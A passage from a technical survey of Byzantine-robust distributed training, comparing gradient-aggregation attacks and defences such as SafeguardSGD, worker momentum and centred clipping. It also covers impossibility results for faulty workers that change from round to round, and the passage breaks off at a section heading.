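Two papers use the name "mimic" for different attacks. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026), the faulty workers copy one fixed honest worker. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026), they behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send −2 times the honest average. The second attack is a delayed version of Xie and colleagues' attack, so results for the two aren't comparable.

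### Newer tests of the same attacks

The 2018 and 2019 accuracies come from small networks that are weak by current standards. The attacks still work against many rules in more recent tests with better models.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) simulated 200 workers with different data, 10% to 40% of them faulty. On CIFAR-10, the *A Little Is Enough* attack severely reduced accuracy under many of the existing rules. Their own method, which learns a weight for each worker during training, did about as well as the best existing rule.

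Bolatov and colleagues trained a small language model on Shakespeare with 3 of 20 workers faulty. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With their training method, *A Little Is Enough* with a shift of one standard deviation did slightly more harm than the less subtle attack of reversing the faulty workers' gradients. Perplexity was 10.6 to 10.7 under the first attack and 10.2 to 10.3 under the second.

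The most detailed recent comparison is the 2026 study by Malinovsky and colleagues. It tests Muon, an optimizer that adjusts the update to each matrix of parameters so that no single direction dominates. They trained an 11-million-parameter image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers that held very different data. Five of the workers were faulty in the attacked runs. Workers sent running averages of their gradients, and the server averaged random pairs of workers before applying its rule. The table gives accuracy with Muon.

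| Server's rule | No attack | Faulty workers send −0.1 × honest average | Faulty workers send −1 × honest average | Faulty workers copy one honest worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 89.2% | 88.8% | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| Geometric median | 88.0% | 83.9% | 78.4% | 84.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 70.3% | 60.3% | 28.0% | 64.9% |
| Krum | 54.9% | 22.7% | 25.8% | 46.7% |

As in 2019, the plain average beat every robust rule in the table. The two reversing attacks only shorten the average, to about 78% and 60% of its honest length, and that length doesn't affect Muon's updates. Krum and the coordinate-wise median lost a lot of accuracy even without an attack, much as they did with the rare digits.

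The study also tested *A Little Is Enough* with a shift of only 0.1 standard deviations. With the geometric median, the accuracy of a simpler optimizer that scales each update to a fixed length fell from 49.0% to 34.4%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the attacked runs had 20 honest workers instead of 25. With Muon, accuracy on the worst of the ten classes fell only from 72.4% to 69.5%. A stronger attack, which shifted each entry by about 0.45 standard deviations against the honest average, showed that overall accuracy can hide most of the damage. Muon's overall accuracy fell from 88.0% to 74.0%, while its accuracy on the worst class fell to 25.1%.

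Robust rules were more useful against large faulty gradients. In another test, the attacker tried four candidates each round and used the one that did most harm to the geometric median. The candidates included shifts of about 4.5 and 13 standard deviations per entry, well outside the honest spread. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% under the plain average, no better than guessing among ten classes, and from 88.1% to 36.5% under the geometric median. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore has to choose between a robust rule, which loses some accuracy to small shifts, and the plain average, which large shifts can reduce to guessing.

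Malinovsky and colleagues also trained a 38-million-parameter language model on short stories, with seven honest workers and two extra ones that were either harmless or faulty. The honest workers were the same in both cases, so differences in their data can't explain the results. A shift of about 0.26 standard deviations against the honest average raised perplexity from 1.88 to 1.92 with Muon, and from 5.04 to 6.68 with ordinary gradient steps. The choice of optimizer can therefore greatly affect how much harm the same attack does.

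### What still gives the attacks away

Each attack matches some properties of honest gradients but not others.

| Attack | What it matches | What the attacker must know | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large entry | Total distance from honest gradients | The server's rule, and the honest average or an estimate of it | One extreme entry; identical copies |
| A Little Is Enough | The range of honest values in every entry | Only its own workers' data and the number of workers | Identical copies; a shared shift in the same direction every round |
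| Reversed average, small (against Krum) | Closeness to honest gradients | The honest average or an estimate of it | Identical copies; points against the honest average |
| Reversed average, large (against the median) | Nothing, but the server's result stays within the honest range | The sign of the honest average in each entry | Values beyond every honest one |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum | Distances between honest gradients | Honest gradients or estimates of them | Identical copies; a shared shift, often against the honest average |
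| Mimic (copying) | Every property of a real gradient | One honest worker's message in each round | Exact duplicates of the same worker every round |

Identical copies are the easiest sign to remove, because each faulty worker can add different random noise to its gradient. But this noise also adds to the gradient's distance from the honest ones, which leaves less room for the shift. In the million-entry example, a faulty gradient with as much noise as an honest one and a shift of 3 is about 14.5 from each honest gradient, while two honest gradients are about 14.1 apart. A distance check could detect this difference only if honest workers' noise levels agreed to within about 2%. Ten such faulty workers out of 100 still move the plain average by 0.3, more than half the length of the true gradient late in training.

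The attacker loses more by giving up the constant direction, because only a persistent bias does lasting damage. A server that records each worker's gradients can look for this bias if the same workers stay faulty long enough for it to build up.

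## How records over many rounds expose a fixed set of bad workers

How quickly a server's records expose a faulty worker depends on the size of the worker's shift compared with the honest noise.

### Why a constant shift stands out over time

In each round, an honest worker's value for one entry of the gradient is off by a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Over t rounds, these errors add up to a total with standard deviation σ√t. If a faulty worker also adds a shift of zσ every round, the shifts add up to ztσ. The total shift is then z√t times the standard deviation of the accumulated noise, and this ratio grows with t however small z is.

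Suppose the shift is 0.3σ per round and the server raises an alarm at three standard deviations. After 25 rounds, the shifts total 7.5σ and the noise has a standard deviation of 5σ, so the worker is 1.5 standard deviations out. After 100 rounds, the shifts total 30σ and the noise has a standard deviation of 10σ, so the worker reaches three standard deviations and the server raises the alarm. A shift of zσ takes about (3/z)² rounds to detect, so a shift of 0.1σ takes about 900.

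The server doesn't know the true gradient, which also changes from round to round. But in each round, all workers compute their gradients at the same parameters. If they also sample from the same data, the true gradients add up to the same total for every honest worker, so the server can compare the workers' totals with one another.

An alarm set at three standard deviations would also flag honest workers. An honest worker's total deviates that far in about 0.27% of checks, and the server checks every worker in every round. Practical thresholds therefore have to be somewhat higher, which delays the detection of bad workers.

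The same calculation works for whole gradients if σ is now the noise of the whole gradient. After t rounds, the squared distance between two honest totals is about 2tσ². In the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, a faulty gradient has almost no noise, so the squared distance between a faulty total and an honest one is about tσ² + z²t²σ². With z = 0.3, the faulty total is closer to the honest totals than they are to each other for the first 11 rounds, for the same reason that Krum selects such gradients. By round 100, it is about 2.2 times as far from an honest total as two honest totals are from each other.

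Allen-Zhu and colleagues measured these distances while training an image classifier under this attack, with the same shift. At round 100, the honest totals were 5.3 to 6.3 apart, and every faulty total was at least 12.5 from every honest one.

If an attacker keeps changing direction, its shifts don't add up over the rounds, but they also do little lasting damage. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) reversed the sign of the shift every round, and training with the trimmed mean converged normally.

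### An early blacklist for convex losses

ByzantineSGD, Alistarh and colleagues' scheme for convex losses, keeps two totals for each worker. One is the sum of its gradients. The other is the sum of the inner products between each gradient and the model's displacement from its starting point. The server permanently removes a worker if either total is too far from the median worker's, or if any single gradient is too far from the others. The thresholds for the totals grow with the square root of the number of rounds.

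Together, the two totals account for the harm a worker can do. In a convex problem, the harm in round t depends mainly on the inner product of the gradient's error with xₜ − x*, where xₜ is the current model and x* is the best one. Although x* is unknown, xₜ − x* is the sum of xₜ − x₁, which the server can compute, and x₁ − x*, which never changes. The inner products account for the harm from the first part, and the summed gradients account for the harm from the second. A worker that passes both tests for the whole run may still be faulty, but it can't have done much harm in total.

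With n workers, a fraction δ of them faulty, the final loss after T rounds is above the minimum by at most about 1/√(nT) + δ/√T, leaving out constants and minor terms. The first term would be there even if every worker were honest, and the second comes from the faulty workers. Alistarh and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors. With 100 workers, 10 of them faulty, the two terms are equal. Both shrink to zero as training continues, whereas a rule that keeps no record of earlier rounds can leave a permanent error.

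The scheme has a serious weakness when used to train neural networks, which aren't convex. Its thresholds allow for the noise of a whole run, so a worker can behave honestly for most of training and then fit all the deviation they permit into a short burst. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tried this with 4 of 10 workers faulty. For five passes over the data, the faulty workers multiplied their gradients by −5, which made the average of all ten about −1.4 times the honest gradient. Training usually collapsed within one pass. When the attack came near the end, accuracy fell to 11% within two passes and never recovered above 40%. The faulty workers' totals stayed within the range of honest ones, so the server had no basis for removing them.

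### SafeguardSGD

SafeguardSGD, the method that Allen-Zhu and colleagues proposed for non-convex losses, limits such bursts by adding up gradients over shorter periods. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It adds each remaining worker's gradient to two totals for that worker, one over a short window of rounds and one over a long window. Each total restarts from zero when its window ends.
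2. For each window, it finds a median worker, whose total lies within a set threshold of the totals of more than half the workers.
3. It permanently removes any worker whose total is more than twice the threshold from the median worker's in either window.
4. It averages the gradients of the remaining workers and updates the model.

The thresholds grow with the square root of the window length and include a logarithmic factor so that, with high probability, the server never removes an honest worker. The proof uses the short window to show that the gradient becomes small, and the long one to show that training doesn't get stuck at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall.

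A faulty worker can stay below the thresholds, but this limits the damage it can do. The short window lasts roughly 1/η rounds, where η is the learning rate. The parameters can't move far in that time, so the true gradient stays roughly the same. The harm a worker does in the window is therefore roughly the inner product of that gradient with the worker's total deviation, which the threshold limits. With a threshold of three standard deviations, a worker's average shift can't exceed 0.13σ per round over a 500-round window, or 0.055σ over a 3,000-round window. A worker that makes larger shifts reaches the threshold in fewer rounds. If it reverses direction to keep its total deviation small, it undoes most of its earlier damage.

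SafeguardSGD needs on the order of (δ² + 1/n)/ε⁴ rounds to bring the gradient's norm down to ε, where n is the number of workers and δ is the share that are faulty. With 100 workers, 10 of them faulty, that is twice as many rounds as 100 honest workers would need. With 1,000 workers and the same faulty share, it is 11 times as many as 1,000 honest workers would need. Adding workers beyond about 1/δ² barely speeds up training.

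Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 in 2020, again with 4 of 10 workers faulty. They used windows of 500 and 3,000 rounds. Training on the honest workers alone gave 91.7% accuracy. The table also includes Zeno, a rule that scores each gradient by how much it would lower the loss on a small sample of data.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median | Krum | Zeno |
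|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough*, shift of 0.3 standard deviations | 91.8% | 22.0% | 21.4% | 21.5% | 33.4% |
| Faulty workers send −1 × their gradient | 92.1% | 59.7% | 22.0% | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| Faulty workers send gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4% | 74.4% | 29.4% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Faulty workers send −0.6 × their gradient | 89.3% | 23.1% | 21.4% | 12.5% | 74.5% |
| Faulty workers send −0.7 × their gradient | 92.1% | 20.0% | 21.6% | 15.2% | 33.4% |

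SafeguardSGD caught all four faulty workers within 150 rounds under the first two attacks. It caught none of the workers that sent old gradients, but they did no noticeable harm.

The comparison with honest training is more informative than the one with the other rules, because the test conditions were unfavourable to those rules. Each worker used only ten images per round, so the gradients were very noisy. The version of the geometric median in this test returned a single worker's gradient, and Krum isn't designed for 4 faulty workers out of 10. When the faulty workers reversed their gradients, a plain average of all ten workers' gradients reached 81.4%, better than any of the four rival rules.

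Allen-Zhu and colleagues chose the factor −0.6 to do as much damage as possible without triggering the thresholds. It lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. With −0.7, the server caught some of the faulty workers and the drop in accuracy disappeared. The damage at −0.6 was small partly because the average still pointed the right way, with six honest gradients and four at −0.6 giving 36% of the honest gradient. The researchers also tried three learning rates for each combination and reported the best result, so a larger step could partly make up for the shorter average gradient. The same attack did more harm on CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes, where it reduced accuracy from 68.0% to 60.0%.

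The guarantee assumes that an honest gradient is never more than a fixed distance from the true one. Karimireddy and colleagues object that this excludes even normally distributed noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that their results still hold, apart from logarithmic factors, if large errors are possible but very rare. Neither assumption covers noise with frequent extreme values, which can make an honest worker's total look faulty.

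### Worker momentum and centred clipping

The method that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed doesn't accuse or remove anyone. Each worker keeps a record of its own gradients and sends a running average, known as worker momentum. The server combines these averages with a robust rule, such as centred clipping:

1. Worker i computes its gradient gᵢ, updates its average to mᵢ = β × (old mᵢ) + (1 − β) × gᵢ, and sends mᵢ.
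2. The server starts from v, its combined result from the previous round, and computes the difference mᵢ − v for each worker. It shortens any difference longer than the clipping radius τ to length τ.
3. It adds the average of these differences to v, which gives the new combined result.
4. It moves the parameters by −η times that result.

For example, suppose v = 1.0, τ = 0.5 and the workers send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and −29.4. The differences from v are −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.5 and −30.4, and clipping changes the last to −0.5. Their average is then −0.02, so the new result is 0.98. The faulty worker still has some influence, but no more than an honest worker whose value differs from v by 0.5.

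Clipping alone wouldn't stop small shifts, so the method also needs momentum. Momentum is a running average over about 1/(1 − β) rounds, and its noise settles at σ√((1 − β)/(1 + β)), which is 0.23σ for β = 0.9 and 0.07σ for β = 0.99. Averaging reduces the noise but not a constant shift. A shift of 0.3σ is therefore 0.3 standard deviations of the honest messages without momentum, 1.3 with β = 0.9 and 4.2 with β = 0.99.

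An attacker who knows this can make the shift smaller to match, so momentum doesn't necessarily expose the attacker, but it does limit the bias they can add. The bias that a robust rule allows is proportional to the spread of the honest messages, so β = 0.99 reduces it about fourteenfold. But with a longer memory, the average includes gradients from older parameters and becomes out of date if the model moves quickly. In the proof, 1 − β is proportional to the learning rate, so a longer memory requires smaller steps.

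Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most on the order of

σ√((1/n + δ)/T).

This also shrinks to zero with more rounds. With 100 workers, 10 of them faulty, reaching a given value of the bound takes 11 times as many rounds as it would with 100 honest workers. SafeguardSGD's bound requires only twice as many, but under stricter assumptions about the noise. The full version of the momentum bound also multiplies δ by the rule's robustness constant, and the proven constant for centred clipping is very large. So the theorem shows that the error eventually disappears but doesn't give a realistic estimate of how long that takes. In a variant that corrects the running average for the model's movement, the error falls like T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2).

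Karimireddy and colleagues ran tests on CIFAR-10 in 2021 using 25 workers with small batches. Five workers were faulty in most tests, and 11 were faulty in the test of Xie and colleagues' reversed average. Momentum generally improved every rule they tried. Centred clipping with momentum did best in almost all cases, and against both *A Little Is Enough* and the reversed average it performed very nearly as well as training without faulty workers.

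### An attack on the clipping centre

Özfatura and colleagues found that the clipping centre is also a weak point. The server clips around its previous result, and anyone who receives the model can work out that result by dividing the last change in the parameters by the learning rate. Their attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation, starts from that point instead of from the current honest average:

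1. The attacker recovers the server's previous result.
2. It chooses a direction at right angles to that result, or to a mixture of that result and the current honest average.
3. Each faulty worker sends the previous result plus a perturbation of length 1 in that direction.

If the clipping radius is 1, the server doesn't shorten the faulty messages. With a smaller radius, it shortens the perturbation but leaves its direction unchanged. Momentum helps the attacker because it makes the server's result change slowly from round to round. The direction at right angles to that result also changes slowly, so the perturbations add up.

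A check on direction wouldn't necessarily help, because faulty messages can be closer in direction to the previous result than honest ones are. With β = 0.9 and a radius of 1, the average cosine similarity to the previous result (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was 0.44 for faulty messages and 0.07 for honest ones.

Özfatura and colleagues closely followed the earlier CIFAR-10 set-up, with 5 of 25 workers faulty. The table shows how much momentum helps against the older attack and how much of that benefit the new attack removes.

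| Server's rule | Attack | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, radius 1 | *A Little Is Enough* | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| Centred clipping, radius 1 | Relocated orthogonal perturbation | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| Trimmed mean | *A Little Is Enough* | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |
| Trimmed mean | Relocated orthogonal perturbation | 60.7% | 61.9% | 65.9% |
| Geometric median | *A Little Is Enough* | 31.9% | 32.3% | 72.3% |
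| Geometric median | Relocated orthogonal perturbation | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.6% |

Every rule in the table did better against the attack with momentum (β = 0.99) than without it. With only one faulty worker in 25, centred clipping reached 60.4% accuracy under the attack without momentum and 85.1% with β = 0.99, the latter within two points of its results under the other attacks. None of the three rules keeps a separate total for each worker, so these results don't show whether the attack would also get past a method like SafeguardSGD, where a steady perturbation would add up in the faulty workers' totals.

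Özfatura and colleagues also proposed a repair called sequential centred clipping. The server divides the workers into small groups, partly at random, and processes one group at a time. It averages the group's messages, clips that average around the current centre, and uses the result as the centre for the next group. The attacker can no longer predict the centre that applies to each faulty message. With β = 0.9, this restored most of the lost accuracy in their tests. The repair is weaker against *A Little Is Enough*, because several faulty workers can end up in the same group.

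### What later work kept

Worker momentum is now standard, while centred clipping is one choice among several. Malinovsky and colleagues kept the running averages, with β = 0.9, in their 2026 tests but used the geometric median instead of centred clipping. They point out that the analysis of centred clipping needs a radius matched to the spread of the honest messages, and that spread isn't available to the server.

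Test results differ on how much the radius matters. Karimireddy and colleagues got good accuracy with radii from 0.1 to 1,000, but they didn't use momentum. Özfatura and colleagues found that training tended to diverge at radii of 10 or more. With β = 0.99 and workers that held different data, a radius of 0.1 prevented the model from learning even when every worker was honest.

Methods that clip changes between rounds have a similar problem. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, proved that clipping the differences between gradients can keep training robust when only some workers take part in each round. But *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) reports that this method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, had the lowest accuracy of those compared in tests with 20 honest workers and no faulty ones. The paper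 attributes this to bias from clipping, which can be avoided only by carefully tuning the clipping limit. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) extends momentum itself, combining double momentum with variance reduction.

Differences between workers' data remain a problem for all these records. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) warns that such differences make honest workers' running averages drift apart, which can weaken or break the server's rule. Momentum, like variance reduction, shrinks only the random noise. Data differences can also cause a blacklist to flag an honest worker. If the worker's unusual data shift its gradients by 0.3σ every round, its total grows exactly as a faulty worker's would, and the alarm goes off after about 100 rounds.

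### The assumption behind the guarantees

The guarantees for ByzantineSGD, SafeguardSGD and worker momentum all assume a fixed set of faulty workers, because a total or running average reveals a bias only if the same worker keeps contributing to that bias.

Suppose a worker shifts its gradients by 0.3σ in only one round out of ten. Its average shift is 0.03σ, so the alarm at three standard deviations takes about 10,000 rounds to go off instead of 100. If ten workers take turns doing this, each round still has one faulty worker, and the model receives the same bias as it would if a single worker were faulty in every round.

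## Why no record helps when the faulty workers change every round

The alarm goes off late if ten workers out of many take turns being faulty, and never goes off if every worker takes a turn, because all the totals shift together and the server can only compare workers with one another. Another kind of record wouldn't help either, because a theorem that Karimireddy and colleagues proved about rules without such records extends, with one more step, to every possible record.

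### Rules that ignore names

The theorem is about permutation-invariant algorithms. In each round, the server receives a list of n gradients, one from each worker. An algorithm is permutation-invariant if shuffling the lists does not change its result, even when each round's list is shuffled differently.

The plain average, the medians, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all have this property. So do some methods that use information from earlier rounds. Centred clipping without worker momentum starts from the server's previous result, and a server can also keep a running average of its own combined gradients, but neither method uses the workers' identities. ByzantineSGD, SafeguardSGD and worker momentum lack the property because they track each worker across rounds.

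Karimireddy and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that every memoryless rule is permutation-invariant. A rule that always follows worker 3 is memoryless, but shuffling the list of gradients changes its result. Such a rule is of little use, since worker 3 may be faulty.

### The proof

Let the loss be μx²/2, where the curvature μ sets how steep the bowl is. The theorem applies when there are enough workers that δn ≥ 4(1 + ln T). After T rounds, any permutation-invariant algorithm can then have an expected loss that exceeds the minimum by an amount of order δσ²/μ.

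As in the one-round version, the proof compares an honest world with a faulty one, but here each world is a whole training problem, and the two problems have different best parameters. Let q = δ/6.

1. In the honest world, the loss is μx²/2 − Gx with G = σ√q, and the best parameter is G/μ. Every worker is honest. Each one independently sends μx − σ/√q with probability q and μx otherwise. These values average to the true gradient, μx − G, and their variance is σ²(1 − q), which is within the limit of σ².
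2. In the faulty world, the loss is μx²/2 and the best parameter is 0. Honest workers send exactly μx, with no noise. In each round, the faulty workers randomly draw the number of rare values that the honest world would have produced. That many of them send μx − σ/√q, and the other faulty workers send μx.
3. The imitation fails only if the number drawn, C, exceeds the number of faulty workers. Its average is nq, a sixth of δn. Chernoff's bound, a standard limit on how far such counts stray, gives P[C > (1 + γ)nq] ≤ exp(−γnq/2) for any γ ≥ 2. Choosing γ as the larger of 2 and 2(1 + ln T)/(nq) makes the right side at most 1/(eT). The condition on n then guarantees that (1 + γ)nq is at most two thirds of δn. Over T rounds, the total chance of failure is at most 1/e, so the imitation lasts the whole run at least 63% of the time.
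4. While it lasts, the server receives the same numbers in both worlds, though possibly from different workers. A permutation-invariant algorithm therefore chooses the same parameters in every round and ends at the same x. But the two best parameters are G/μ apart, so x can't be right in both worlds.

The published proof contains three errors, but the argument holds once they are corrected. The inequality at the end of step 3 is printed backwards, as (1 + γ)nq ≥ δn, which would mean that there might be too few faulty workers. The proof also omits μ from the honest gradient in the faulty world and uses δ instead of q in the faulty value. Taken literally, these last two errors would let the server tell the worlds apart.

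The proof's constant is also too large. The proof ends with δσ²/(6μ), which is μ times the squared distance between the two best parameters. The best compromise is halfway between them, where the loss exceeds the minimum by G²/(8μ) = δσ²/(48μ) in each world. After allowing for runs in which the imitation fails, the guaranteed error in the worse of the two worlds is about δσ²/(76μ). The theorem still holds because it claims only the order of magnitude.

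### A worked example

With σ = 1, μ = 1, δ = 0.3 and T = 1,000, the rare value has probability q = 0.05 and lies 1/√0.05 ≈ 4.47 below the usual one. The best parameter is 0.224 in the honest world and 0 in the faulty one. The condition on n becomes 0.3n ≥ 31.6, so the theorem requires at least 106 workers, of which up to 31 may be faulty. On average, only about five workers send the rare value each round.

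The table shows where different rules settle, ignoring small random movements.

| Server's rule | Final parameter in both worlds | Excess loss, honest world | Excess loss, faulty world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.224 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Median | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Halfway compromise | 0.112 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

So the theorem doesn't say that every run goes wrong, only that no permutation-invariant rule is right in both worlds.

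An excess loss of 0.006 is large compared with the roughly 0.000005 that a server could reach using the same 106,000 gradients if it knew all 106 workers were honest. Longer training doesn't help, because the number of workers the proof needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. For a run of a million rounds, the proof needs 198 workers.

The failure doesn't depend on differences between workers' data either. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023), which covers a wider class of problems, including games between two models, restates the theorem and notes that it holds even if all honest workers have the same objective.

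### What names add when the faulty workers stay the same

When the faulty workers stay the same, tracking each worker across rounds removes this error, as the guarantees for worker momentum show. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) studies how much error remains without momentum. When workers share the same data, the paper's bound on the squared gradient includes a term of order κσ² that never shrinks, where κ is the rule's robustness coefficient.

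They also proved that the bound without momentum can't be improved for rules in general. Their proof constructs a rule that makes the largest error its coefficient allows in every round, so other rules with the same coefficient may do better. But the proof suggests that a poor rule can leave more error than the share of faulty workers alone would imply.

Their tests on MNIST used 17 workers. When the workers had similar data, computed each gradient from one image, and none were faulty, the robust rules did much worse than plain averaging if training didn't use momentum, but about as well if it did.

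In the worked example, a server that counts each worker's rare values can easily distinguish the faulty world from the honest one after 100 rounds, although any single round looks the same in both. In the faulty world, the same 31 workers send all the rare values, and the other 75 never send one. In the honest world, a worker has only a 0.6% chance of going 100 rounds without sending one.

### Redrawing the faulty workers each round

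Now suppose a new set of 31 workers, chosen at random, is faulty in each round. As before, the faulty workers draw the number of rare values to send, and that many of them each send one.

Suppose five workers send the rare values in some round. In the faulty world, every group of five is equally likely to be the senders, because the faulty set and the senders within it are both random. The same is true in the honest world, because all workers draw independently with the same probability. Earlier rounds make no difference in either world. Every labelled history, meaning the full list of who sent what in which round, therefore has the same probability in both worlds, except for the small chance that a draw exceeds 31.

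The server now learns nothing from recording which worker sent each value. Over 1,000 rounds, each worker sends about 50 rare values in both worlds. Totals, running averages, reputation scores and any other statistic of the history also have the same distribution in both worlds. So the algorithm's final parameter does too, and the error from the theorem remains however much history the algorithm stores.

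Karimireddy and colleagues state this conclusion in a remark but don't write out the argument. Dorfman and colleagues cite it as an established result that convergence is impossible when the faulty workers change in every round. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had already noticed that memoryless rules are vulnerable to small persistent shifts, while methods that use history need a fixed faulty set. The impossibility result means that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid both problems using the gradients alone.

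Knowing which worker sent a gradient is useful only while that worker's behaviour stays the same. If each faulty set lasts for K rounds and the model moves slowly, the server can average each worker's gradients over those rounds. This divides the noise variance by K and reduces the error that faulty workers can hide by roughly the same factor. When the faulty set changes every round, K = 1 and the server has only one gradient from each worker to use, so averaging reduces neither.

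### The same limit in statistics

When the faulty workers are redrawn every round, the problem becomes an older one, Huber's contamination model, in which each sample has a fixed probability of coming from a distribution that an adversary chose. Training fits this model if each worker is independently faulty with probability 0.05 in each round and every faulty worker sends the rare value. The number of faulty workers then has no cap, and the two worlds match exactly for any number of workers and rounds.

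*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives the general principle that an adversary who contaminates a share ε of the samples can make two distributions indistinguishable, even with infinitely many samples, if the total variation distance between them is at most ε/(1 − ε). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes a stronger adversary, who can replace the distribution of the samples with any other within total variation distance ε.

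Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024) studied training on such data in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*. Their adversary inspects the samples and replaces up to a fraction ε of them. If the parameters must stay in a region of diameter D, the best achievable excess loss includes a term of order Dσ√ε, where σ is now the largest noise in any one direction. More samples reduce the other term, which comes from ordinary sampling error, but not this one.

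Their result agrees with the theorem about workers. As the bowl gets flatter, μ shrinks and the error δσ²/μ grows without limit, but the best parameters also move further apart. If they can be at most D apart, μ must be at least about σ√δ/D, and at that value the error is Dσ√δ.

### Which assumptions could be dropped

Even a few changing faulty workers can do harm in a long run. Dorfman and colleagues note that the theorem applies when the number of faulty workers is logarithmic in the number of rounds, but this condition on n is stricter than necessary because Chernoff's bound is loose. With only 20 workers, at most six of them faulty at once, the imitation in the worked example lasts all 1,000 rounds about 97% of the time.

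A different pair of worlds removes the condition. Three workers each send either x − 1 or x + 1. In the honest world, each sends x − 1 with probability 0.6, so the best parameter is 0.2. In the faulty world, honest workers send each value with probability 0.5, so the best parameter is 0. One randomly chosen worker is faulty in each round and knows what the other two sent. It sends x − 1 with probability 0.744 if neither of them did, 0.796 if one did and 0.864 if both did.

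The number of workers that send x − 1 then has exactly the same distribution in both worlds. For example, all three do so with probability 0.25 × 0.864 = 0.216 in one world and 0.6³ = 0.216 in the other. Each worker is also equally likely to be among them, so the histories labelled by worker have the same distribution however long training lasts. A single faulty worker can therefore be enough to make the two worlds indistinguishable. The same construction works with more honest workers, but the distance between the two worlds' best parameters shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

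The proof depends on noise. If all honest workers computed exact gradients on the same data, they would send identical vectors, and the server could follow the majority in every round. Variance reduction can make their vectors nearly identical when the training data are a fixed, finite set. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) uses it when different workers take part in different rounds. But Dorfman and colleagues point out that guarantees of this kind don't cover the loss on new data.

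Exact gradients also aren't enough if the workers hold different data, because those differences cause a separate error. In Ruan and colleagues' tests with very different data and 64 images per gradient, momentum made almost no difference, and the versions with and without it both did worse than plain averaging.

The proof also assumes that each worker computes only one gradient per round. Suppose each worker instead computes 100 gradients at the same parameters and stays either honest or faulty throughout the round. In the honest world of the worked example, more than 99% of workers would send at least one rare value, compared with at most 30% in the faulty world. Knowing which worker sent each gradient becomes useful again, but only within the round. This is why one of Dorfman and colleagues' methods works without modification if the faulty set changes only between rounds. If the set can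 also change from one gradient to the next, the problem returns.

A small amount of trusted information would let the server distinguish the honest world from the faulty one. Suppose the server knows that one particular worker is always honest. In the honest world, that worker sends a rare value in 5% of rounds, and in the faulty world it never does. The chance that it sends none in 59 rounds in the honest world is below 5%. Allen-Zhu and colleagues mention earlier work that assumes such a worker but chose not to rely on one.

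Trusted data can serve the same purpose. In *Bant* (2025), the server weights the workers by how much their updates improve a trial loss. The analysis of one version requires at least one honest machine in each round, which may be the server and may differ from round to round. Ruan and colleagues leave such methods out of their theory because the server often has no clean data.

Finally, the proof assumes that nobody repeats a worker's calculation. If a second, honest worker used the same parameters and data sample, it would get the rare value in the honest world and the ordinary value in the faulty one. The server could then check whether a value is correct instead of judging whether it is plausible. Karimireddy and colleagues consider such methods suitable for a data centre whose operator controls all the machines, but not for training on private data spread across untrusted devices.

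### Does registering the workers solve the problem?

Registering participants in advance, as Karimireddy and colleagues propose, stops a worker from posing as another worker or as several at once. The argument with redrawn workers already assumes that every message comes from the worker whose name it carries, so registration doesn't affect it. The server can tell that worker 17 sent a value but not whether worker 17 was faulty at the time, and worker 17's past behavior doesn't help determine this.

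Registration does help if an attacker controls a limited set of machines. If 31 of the 106 workers belong to the attacker, those 31 can take turns misbehaving, but the other 75 remain honest throughout, so a long record can still be useful. The impossibility result requires faults to spread across the workers over time, so that no lasting honest majority stands out. Whether a record helps therefore depends on how many workers are ever faulty during the run, as well as how many are faulty at once.

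Poisoned data can change which workers are faulty from round to round without any impersonation. Dorfman and colleagues note that some of a worker's gradients may be contaminated while others are clean, depending on which data it samples. Suppose that 0.2% of the samples on every worker are poisoned and each gradient uses 32 samples. In a typical round, a random 6% or so of the workers then send a contaminated gradient. All of them are properly registered, and blacklisting any of them would remove a worker that is no worse than the rest.

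Intermittent hardware faults can also move between registered machines, but they may do less damage than the faults in the proof. There, the faulty workers send values that look like rare honest ones and all push the model in the same direction. Faults whose errors average to zero would add noise without leaving this permanent error. The theorem therefore shows that no record of gradients can guarantee convergence when hardware is faulty, but it doesn't show that ordinary faults will prevent convergence.

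## How switching defeats exclusion, resets and momentum in practice

The impossibility proof redraws the faulty workers in every round, but the defences described so far can fail under much slower switching. Each defence needs a certain number of rounds to expose a faulty worker or to stop being affected by a past fault, and it can fail when the faults move between workers faster than that.

### Permanent exclusion

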